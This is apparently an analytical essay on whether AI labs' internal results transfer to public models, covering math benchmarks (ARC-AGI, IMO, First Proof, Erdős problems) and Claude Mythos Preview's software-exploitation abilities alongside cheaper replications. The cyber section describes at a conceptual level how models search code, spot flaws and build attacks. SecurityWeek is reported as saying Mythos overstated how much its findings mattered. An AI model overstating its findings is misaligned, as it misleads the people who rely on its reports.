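The high setting might have come closer to the preview, but o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been between 30% and 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and expected a complete run to score below 82%, because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier.

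ARC Prize lists five differences between the preview and the released o3:

1. OpenAI used a different model.
2. The released model accepts images, while the preview handled only text.
3. Customers cannot give the released model as much computation as the preview had.
4. The preview's training included 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. OpenAI did not train the released model on them directly, though it probably saw some of them online.
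5. OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other products.

The released o3's smaller computing budget probably explains a good part of the drop. Both versions scored higher with more computation. Moving from the low to the medium setting added 12 points to the released o3's score, and giving the preview about 172 times as much computation also added 12. Even at the smaller of its two budgets, the preview used about 335,000 tokens per task.

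Training on the puzzles could also explain part of the difference in scores. The test tasks were new to the preview, but practice on similar ones may have taught it the format and the usual kinds of rule. In December ARC Prize said it had not yet tested a version without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown. Tuning for chat may also have lowered the score somewhat, if it taught the model to settle on an answer sooner. Image input is the least likely cause, since the preview solved the puzzles from text alone.

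The released model differed from the preview, which explains little by itself but makes the other explanations hard to separate. Running the released model with 6 and then 1,024 samples per task would have isolated the effect of the compute budget, but ARC Prize tested only the settings that customers could choose. The cause hardly mattered to customers in April 2025, because OpenAI offered them neither the preview model nor its compute budget.

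### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Tuning can change a result even when the budget stays much the same. The public website LMArena ranks models by the votes of users, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. A note in the announcement said the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. A few days later, LMArena tested the weights that people could download, which were different, and they ranked 32nd.

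LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers users had compared. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis. The fall of thirty places therefore reflects how much users liked the answers, and doesn't show that the downloadable version was worse by a similar margin at tasks such as programming.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before the release. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations of that error too high. A company that announces only its highest rating will therefore tend to overstate how good even that version is.

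### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems over two days, worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. OpenAI used an unreleased general-purpose model. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and the Olympiad's graders marked its solutions.

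MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave the same six problems to five public models. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with about 31%, or 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. OpenAI's o3 got about half as many points as Gemini. Someone who knew only of the two gold medals would have greatly overestimated these models.

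But MathArena's result also understated what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do. Within days, Huang and Yang (2025) had used it to solve five of the six problems, as they describe in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. In their scaffold, the model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A separate prompt then has it report errors and gaps, and it uses the report to correct the solution. The scaffold accepts a solution only after it has passed this check five times in a row. At first they included hints for two of the problems, such as to try induction, but they later got the same result without hints. With the scaffold, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also solved five problems each, after scoring about 38% and 21% under MathArena's procedure.

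MathArena allowed a generous 32 attempts, but its procedure had no way to repair a proof that was nearly right, and choosing among 32 flawed proofs doesn't produce a correct one. The test therefore had low power to detect this capability, though it fairly measured what the models did with that procedure.

Versions of a system that share a name can also perform differently. Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August 2025, less than two weeks after Deep Think's gold medal. This version was faster than the one that won gold, but it reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests.

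*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more recent case that also involves a public model and a new scaffold. Three mathematicians wanted an algebraic proof of the Miyaoka–Mori criterion, a result in algebraic geometry. They tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in the ordinary web interface and got no solution, even after many rounds of mathematical guidance. A scaffold called Pharos, using GPT-6 Astra, then found a proof in just under 20 hours with no human help. It established 273 intermediate facts, only 4 of which ended up in the proof. Expert hints did help Pharos, which found the same proof in under 12 hours when given them at the start.

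### First Proof in February 2026

The Olympiad is a poor test of research ability because its problems have short solutions and follow familiar patterns. The mathematicians behind First Proof instead used problems from their own unpublished work. When they tried the February batch on public models, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A nearly identical proof of problem 9 turned out to have been published already. A sketch of the proof of problem 1 had also been online, but the models still could not complete it.

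OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially thought that six of the company's ten proofs were probably right. OpenAI later withdrew its proof for problem 2, leaving at least five. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, seems to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that amateurs and professionals spent the week building scaffolds around public models, but solved only one problem that the bare models had not. Together, the companies solved about eight problems, compared with three solved by the public.

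Howlett gives three possible reasons for the gap: better unreleased models, better private scaffolds, and undisclosed help from mathematicians. OpenAI's staff helped its model by suggesting strategies to retry and, after hearing from experts, asking it to expand parts of its proofs, although First Proof's rules forbade mathematical input from people. Google said Aletheia worked without human intervention. If so, human help can't explain the whole gap, but the February results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the scaffold.

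The same results give a small test of whether success carries over between laboratories. If OpenAI solved five problems, Google solved six, and they solved eight between them, then both solved the same three. Google solved three of the five problems that OpenAI solved and three of the five that it did not, so knowing that OpenAI's model had solved a problem would not have helped predict whether Google's Aletheia had. The two systems were more alike in how many problems they could solve than in which ones, though ten problems are too few to rule out a modest connection.

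### June: public systems only

For the June batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. They admitted only public models, or scaffolds that called public models and whose code they could publish. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

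These rules made the scores much more useful to mathematicians who wanted to know what they could use. They also meant that the June batch could not measure the gap between internal and public models seen in February. The organisers turned down offers to test internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS). *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) notes that Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos were ineligible. OpenAI was the only large company to take part.

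Between them, the systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six, the most of any system. It consisted mainly of GPT-5.5 Pro, with other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as advisers. It might also have solved problem 6, but errors in OpenAI's service used up its time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself solved problem 6 and four others. Momus, a Princeton scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved one, though a software fault partly corrupted that run.

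A scaffold from UCLA, also built around GPT-5.5 Pro, solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did alone. The UCLA run cost $4,799, and the ChatGPT 5.5 Pro run cost $117. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and solved two problems that neither of them did. One was a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation, which ProofCouncil solved with a new approach that impressed the referees. Much more computation therefore led to two extra solutions in one scaffold and none in the other. Even "alone", ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is really several models combined in a private framework, as Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* explains.

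Results had looked much worse a few weeks earlier, in April, when the people who wrote the ten problems tried them on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. None of these models solved any of them. The low score was partly a result of selection, because Abouzaid and colleagues used this test to choose the problems and dropped one after a model immediately reduced it to a known result. They also left out GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not available with a guarantee that OpenAI would keep no data, and stopped each model after 30 minutes. In the June test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took an average of about 39 minutes over the nine problems with recorded times. A reader who took the April result as the limit of public AI would have been wrong about seven of the ten problems.

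### October: the same scaffold with a newer model

The October batch allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of 8. It also introduced negative marks so that leaving a problem blank would score better than submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their models.

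| Batch | System | Main models | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | no outside scaffold | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | no outside scaffold | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
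| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

MerLean ran on GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Someone who judged one by the other's score would have underrated the model or overrated MerLean, so knowing that a system ran on GPT-6 Astra was not enough to predict what it would do.

The extra problems were still expensive. First Proof (2026) puts the cost of the whole run at $36 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so ProofCouncil's two additional problems cost about $926 each. Higher spending did not make up for a weaker model. Humanize, which used a model Moonshot AI had released that summer, cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

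Siege's score of three is harder to interpret. Siege left five problems blank, which the new marking encouraged, and solved three of the other five. It also used Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rather than Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, which ProofCouncil used as one of its advisers. The score is better evidence about that set-up than about Anthropic's models in general.

How useful a score is to a mathematician also depends on the standard the work must meet. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so someone who needs a paper ready to submit can expect less from it than its score of seven out of ten suggests.

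### Counting the failures

For the June and October batches, First Proof reported each system's failures as well as its successes. Companies' announcements often leave out the failures, as OpenAI's did when it reported Astra's ten results. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a more basic error in an earlier announcement. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that people had already published. This showed a useful ability to search the literature, not the announced ability to solve open problems. Astra's ten proofs do not have this problem. Lean, software that checks each step of a formal proof, accepted them.

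*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested four public models and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra close to the one on sale. Each model had one attempt at each of 68 open Erdős conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra proved one conjecture, disproved another, and failed to resolve the other 66. The four public models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

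Astra's attempts cost more than the limit because the testers did not yet know its prices. Most of the failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but this did not count towards its score. Counting that conjecture, the whole run cost roughly $12,000 per conjecture resolved. OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per problem covered only its successes. But the two sets of problems differ, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI had hidden a large number of failures.

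The four zeros don't prove that the other models lack the ability. A model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture, about Astra's success rate, would fail all 68 about one time in eight. One of the four models might be as good as Astra and have failed by chance, though this is unlikely to be true of all four.

### Two refutations on one day

Most of the evidence so far is about what fails to carry over. The best evidence that something does carry over comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether $n$ on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives positions for at most three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every case in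 fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps. Hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems are hard.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. The proof gives an algorithm that counts the solutions in subexponential time: for every $\delta > 0$, it takes fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic published its own refutation. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* says that Anthropic's internal model had found a nearly identical proof on the same day as OpenAI's. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi,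 called the coincidence a complete shock.

Neither model could have copied the other's published proof, because both had finished ten days before either proof appeared. The similarity of the proofs suggests that the two systems succeeded for shared reasons, which is a condition for transfer. Both models had presumably learned from much the same literature and reached a similar level of ability at about the same time. Anyone who learned of OpenAI's result on 17 October would have been right to suspect that Anthropic's best internal model could do the same.

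It's harder to say how often such a guess would be right, because people notice when two laboratories solve the same famous problem on the same day, but nobody publishes a list of the problems that one solved and the other tried and failed to solve. In February the overlap between OpenAI's and Google's solutions was no larger than chance would produce. A success at one leading laboratory seems to be a good sign that its closest rivals are at a similar level, but a weaker sign that they can solve the same problem.

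The refutations are much weaker evidence of what customers can do. Less than two weeks before Anthropic's internal model found its proof, Siege had taken the First Proof test with a public Claude model and solved three problems out of ten. Anyone who judged the internal model by that score would have greatly underestimated it, and could easily overestimate Claude Opus 5.5 by judging it from the refutation. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi adds that releasing a proof does not give other researchers the tools that produced it.

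### How long the public waits

An internal result may still be a good forecast of what a public model will do later. The delay is hard to measure, because a fair comparison needs the same task under similar conditions, and often the solutions are public by the time a new model comes out. These are the closest comparisons available for the results above:

| Internal result | Public match | Delay |
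|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% (December 2025) | 12 months |
| Five of six Olympiad problems (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's scaffold (July 2025) | days |
| Five of ten First Proof problems (February 2026) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, five of ten different problems (tested around 1 June 2026) | under 4 months |

Customers waited twelve months for an OpenAI product that could match the o3 preview's best score. That product, GPT-5.2 Pro, cost about $12 per task, compared with $4,560 for the preview. The Olympiad's delay of a few days applies only to people who had a good scaffold, and people who wanted the ability built into a product had to wait longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* reported soon after the competition that OpenAI's improvements would take several more months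 to reach its commercial models. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems when it had a large budget to check and revise its proofs.

The First Proof comparison is the roughest, because the two models were given different problems. The organisers chose the June problems partly because public models had failed them, which probably made that batch harder for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro than the February batch would have been. Staff also helped OpenAI's internal model in February, while nobody helped ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. OpenAI announced the internal model's ten results around the start of August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was public when First Proof tested it two months later, but nobody has shown that Astra can reproduce those results without having seen the answers.

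Researchers have measured a different delay much more carefully, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models already on sale. *How far behind are open models?* sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five points apart, and compares the dates on which the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. The same method would work for internal and public models if laboratories published dated scores for the internal ones.

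Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models on its general index since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag seems to be longer still in research mathematics. First Proof's referees judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which implies a lag of at least ten months. That estimate rests on one open-weight model in one scaffold. Still, the four-month average would have misled a mathematician who relied on it to expect Kimi K3 to match the closed models of early summer.

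Averages of this kind also tend to be too short. The threshold method leaves out any score that closed models have reached and open ones have not, since that delay has no end date yet, and these delays may turn out to be the longest. Delays between internal and public models also come out too short because they start when a laboratory announces a result, and the internal model may have had the ability for weeks or months by then. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nobody can ever measure the delay by repeating the task, because any model released from now on may have been trained on the proof.

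## The dispute over small models and Claude Mythos Preview

The repeat tests of mathematical results gave each system the whole problem. In April 2026, security researchers repeated only part of a result that Anthropic had just announced, but many readers thought they had repeated all of it. Finding and attacking a software flaw involves several stages of work, and most of the confusion arose because the tests covered different stages.

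### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it held back from the public because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their products first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that exploit them.

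They used a simple scaffold, putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asking Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. It first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then focused on a different file in each run. In a final run, it judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

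About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an attack that took full control of the machine, with no human help after the first request. Another company had already got Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

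The clearest comparison with an earlier model was on the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it produced no working remote attack in several thousand scans.

Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic made its announcement, so the company kept the rest secret. Outsiders who wanted to check its claims had only a handful of published examples.

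### What AISLE tested

Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on giving the published examples to much cheaper models. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Most of the eight models had open weights. Not all were small, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, but the smallest used only 3.6 billion for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

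For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort showed each model only the function that contained it and explained that the function handled data from the network. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw, in which the code copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because it appears only when several conditions hold at once. Fort pointed to one of these conditions in the prompt by telling the models to consider how certain numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the whole flaw. Kimi K2 identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

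Fort stated these limits and did not claim that open models could find and attack such flaws from start to finish. Readers often drew stronger conclusions. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* had a headline about small open models hunting the same bugs, although the article explained that Mythos Preview might still be better at building attacks. In June, a briefing for company boards by the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) cited the eight-out-of-eight result under the heading "Discovery is reproducible at commodity cost".

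### Four stages of an attack

To go from a large codebase to a working attack, a system has to search the code for places worth examining, spot the flaw, reject false alarms and build the attack. Its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{spot}) \times P(\text{confirm}) \times P(\text{build}),$$

where each factor is the chance of completing that stage once the system has completed the earlier ones. Suppose a model always spots a certain flaw when it sees the right function. If it reaches that function half the time, confirms the flaw half the time and builds a working attack 2% of the time, it completes the task once in two hundred tries. (Those figures are invented.) A perfect score on one stage therefore says very little about the whole.

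AISLE's eight-out-of-eight result measured $P(\text{spot})$ for a fairly simple flaw. Fort did the searching himself by choosing the function to show the models. As Fort argues, a good scaffold would also divide a codebase into small pieces before showing them to a model. But that scaffold would have to show the model thousands of harmless functions too, and the first set of tests did not measure how the models respond to those.

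Fort also asked the models how someone might attack the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the operating system's usual defences were missing. The answers were plausible, and AISLE graded them from A to B, but nobody tried the attacks. None of the models proposed the method Mythos Preview had used for the hardest step, though several suggested alternatives that might or might not work. Fort accepted that a model like Mythos Preview stands apart in this kind of engineering, but expected tools to narrow the gap.

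### False alarms

A reader named Chase Brower then ran a test that AISLE had not. He gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six of the models three times each on both versions. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Many of the false alarms were based on the idea that a length could be negative, which the code rules out.

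Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A system that always catches the flaw but raises a false alarm on two thirds of the sound functions will produce

$$9{,}999 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 6{,}666$$

false alarms and one real one. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 1,100 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. A system that labels every function as flawed would also catch the real flaw, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

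The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably well below two thirds. The repaired function still copies network data into a fixed space, and differs from the flawed one mainly in having a check. Most functions do nothing so suspicious. If only one function in twenty looked this dangerous and the others never caused an alarm, there would be about 333 false alarms instead of 6,666, which is still a lot to check to find one flaw.

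The models' results also differed considerably. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs, but a model with a 50% false-alarm rate would do the same one time in eight. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong in all three runs, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

Anthropic's scaffold had a better way to reject false alarms. For memory errors like the one in FreeBSD, Mythos Preview could run the program with a tool that detects the error and crashes the program. A report backed by such a crash is almost certainly real. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false alarm of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They had no equally reliable check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

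Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic also did not say how often Mythos Preview had wrongly flagged sound code. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but that figure doesn't measure the false alarm rate before Anthropic filtered the reports.

### Searching a whole codebase with cheap models

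AISLE answered the complaint about hand-picked functions with a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw several times. The scanner can search the rest of the code for text but cannot run any of it.

Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, which has 1,653 lines. Across six models, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in only 1 of 18 runs after the repair. Three of these models had also taken the earlier test, in which Fort simply showed them the function. In that test they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm in 4 of 9. With the scanner they found it in 6 of 9 and raised a false alarm in 1 of 9. So the review stage removed most of the false alarms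 but also missed the flaw more often. The 1 in 18 figure counts only false reports of this flaw, and the scanner may have raised other false alarms about the same file.

The harder test was the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, and finished in ten hours. All the experiments together cost less than $100. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants and found that several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and AISLE reported another, about 26 years old, that might have security consequences.

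This is good evidence that a cheap model can take part in a real search, but people and stronger tools did much of the work of rejecting false alarms. AISLE also did not report finding the subtler OpenBSD flaw this way or building a working attack.

An independent test suggests that much depends on that review. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, using two open-weight models that fit on a home computer. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the scanner's review. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw but dropped it because it passed only one of three reviews.

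Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the relevant file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17. GPT-OSS-20b upheld the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. Anyone who had stopped after one run would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

The false alarms were more persistent. Gemma's 29 came from about 20,000 lines, and the same rate across the whole kernel would give nearly 11,000. AISLE's scan left only hundreds, perhaps because it used a different model, or because code that handles network messages looks more suspicious than most. clearbluejar then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. Without changing the model, this stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five trials that included it. Such results raise the familiar problem of separating a model's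 contribution from that of its scaffold.

### Tests closer to Anthropic's conditions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave models the whole file instead of only the vulnerable function and asked them to find the vulnerability. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran three leading public models and two models it classed as open-source eight times each. For the OpenBSD flaw, only one of the 40 runs put the right function first, and that answer was incomplete. For the FreeBSD flaw, two of 40 runs did. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after naming a different problem.

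The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. All three leading models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the flaw once and two parts seven times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time. Semgrep's summary says that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. That is too strong for FreeBSD, unless giving the models only the flawed function counts as such a hint.

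Semgrep's test was closer to Anthropic's than AISLE's first one was, but it used a plain prompt rather than a long series of experiments on the running program. Eight runs are also few for a search in which Anthropic expected most attempts to fail. A model with a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each run would miss it in all eight about two thirds of the time. Nobody gave Mythos Preview the same test, so there is no way to tell whether it would have passed.

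Another company got much better results from the same public model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, a public scaffold. The model first divided the file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each one, with permission to read the rest of the code. Each model had three attempts at each flaw:

| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
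|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | found 3 of 3 | found 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | found 3 of 3 | found 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | found 3 of 3 | found 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partly | partly |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | partly | partly |

Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Dividing the file into sections probably explains much of the difference, since the model also did well when Semgrep gave it only the relevant function. A security team that had read only Semgrep's article would have underestimated a model that was already available to buy.

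Vidoc's result is still not a full replication. Its staff knew which file to examine and did not try to build the attack. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections, and Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms the agents raised in the other 41. Scanning one file cost less than $30, so searching a large codebase this way could cost far more than Anthropic spent on OpenBSD.

The table below compares the stages that each study covered.

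| Study | Search | Spot the flaw | Reject false alarms | Build a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | whole codebase | yes | yes, often by running the program | yes |
| Fort, first test | no, function supplied | yes | one repaired function | no, plans only |
| Fort, scanner | whole codebase | yes | partly, with later review by AISLE | no |
| Semgrep | within one file | yes | not reported | no |
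| Vidoc Security | within one file | yes | not reported | no |

Only Anthropic's study covers all four stages, and none of the attempts to match it with cheaper or public models includes a working attack.

### Benchmarks of finding and attacking

Other tests compared Mythos Preview directly with public models. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had early access. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the model was substantially better than its predecessors at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. SecurityWeek reports that in the same evaluation, the model was weaker at confirming that an attack would work and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. It also reports that, with a fixed token budget for finding flaws in websites, the model did better than Opus 4.6 but worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

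Mythos's advantage also depends on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a type of flaw that lets one user of a website see another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run beat it. The comparison was uneven because Mythos ran in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored Mythos's answers by a different method.

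The gap is much wider when the task is to build an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two academic benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the fix for each. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same scaffold, and the only other success on the leaderboard was 2 of 41, with a private scaffold.

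ExploitGym tests models on 898 known flaws, with a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview built a working attack using the intended flaw on 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on 15. The testers had switched off some of the usual defences, and each model ran in the scaffold its developer recommended. Anthropic ran its own models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but ExploitBench's researchers checked the results and transcripts.

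In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not find a similar jump in the ability to discover flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

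### Two versions with one name

Some of the disagreement arose because people had tested different versions of the model, both called Mythos Preview. Anthropic let a few testers use an early checkpoint, then gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version on 7 April. According to Epoch AI, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in security work, so people who said there was little difference between the two models were right about the version they had seen.

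AISI tested both. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in the first round, the early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

In May AISI published results for the newer checkpoint. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that Mythos had gained abilities since its launch. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger checkpoint since launch day, so the May results were a new measurement of a version already in use.

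Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. If both versions had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, the newer one would still have at least three more successes about 13% of the time. The second simulation and Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks make it more likely that the difference is real. XBOW's results may also partly reflect the early version, because Anthropic had invited XBOW to test the model about a month before the launch.

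### AISLE's reply and the curl scans

AISLE's strongest reply is that its claim was always about whole systems. Fort had written that the advantage in this field comes from the scaffold and the security expertise behind it, and the small models were meant to illustrate that. On this view, the fair comparison is between Anthropic's system and AISLE's full product, which is much more capable than the simple scanner. A natural test was curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

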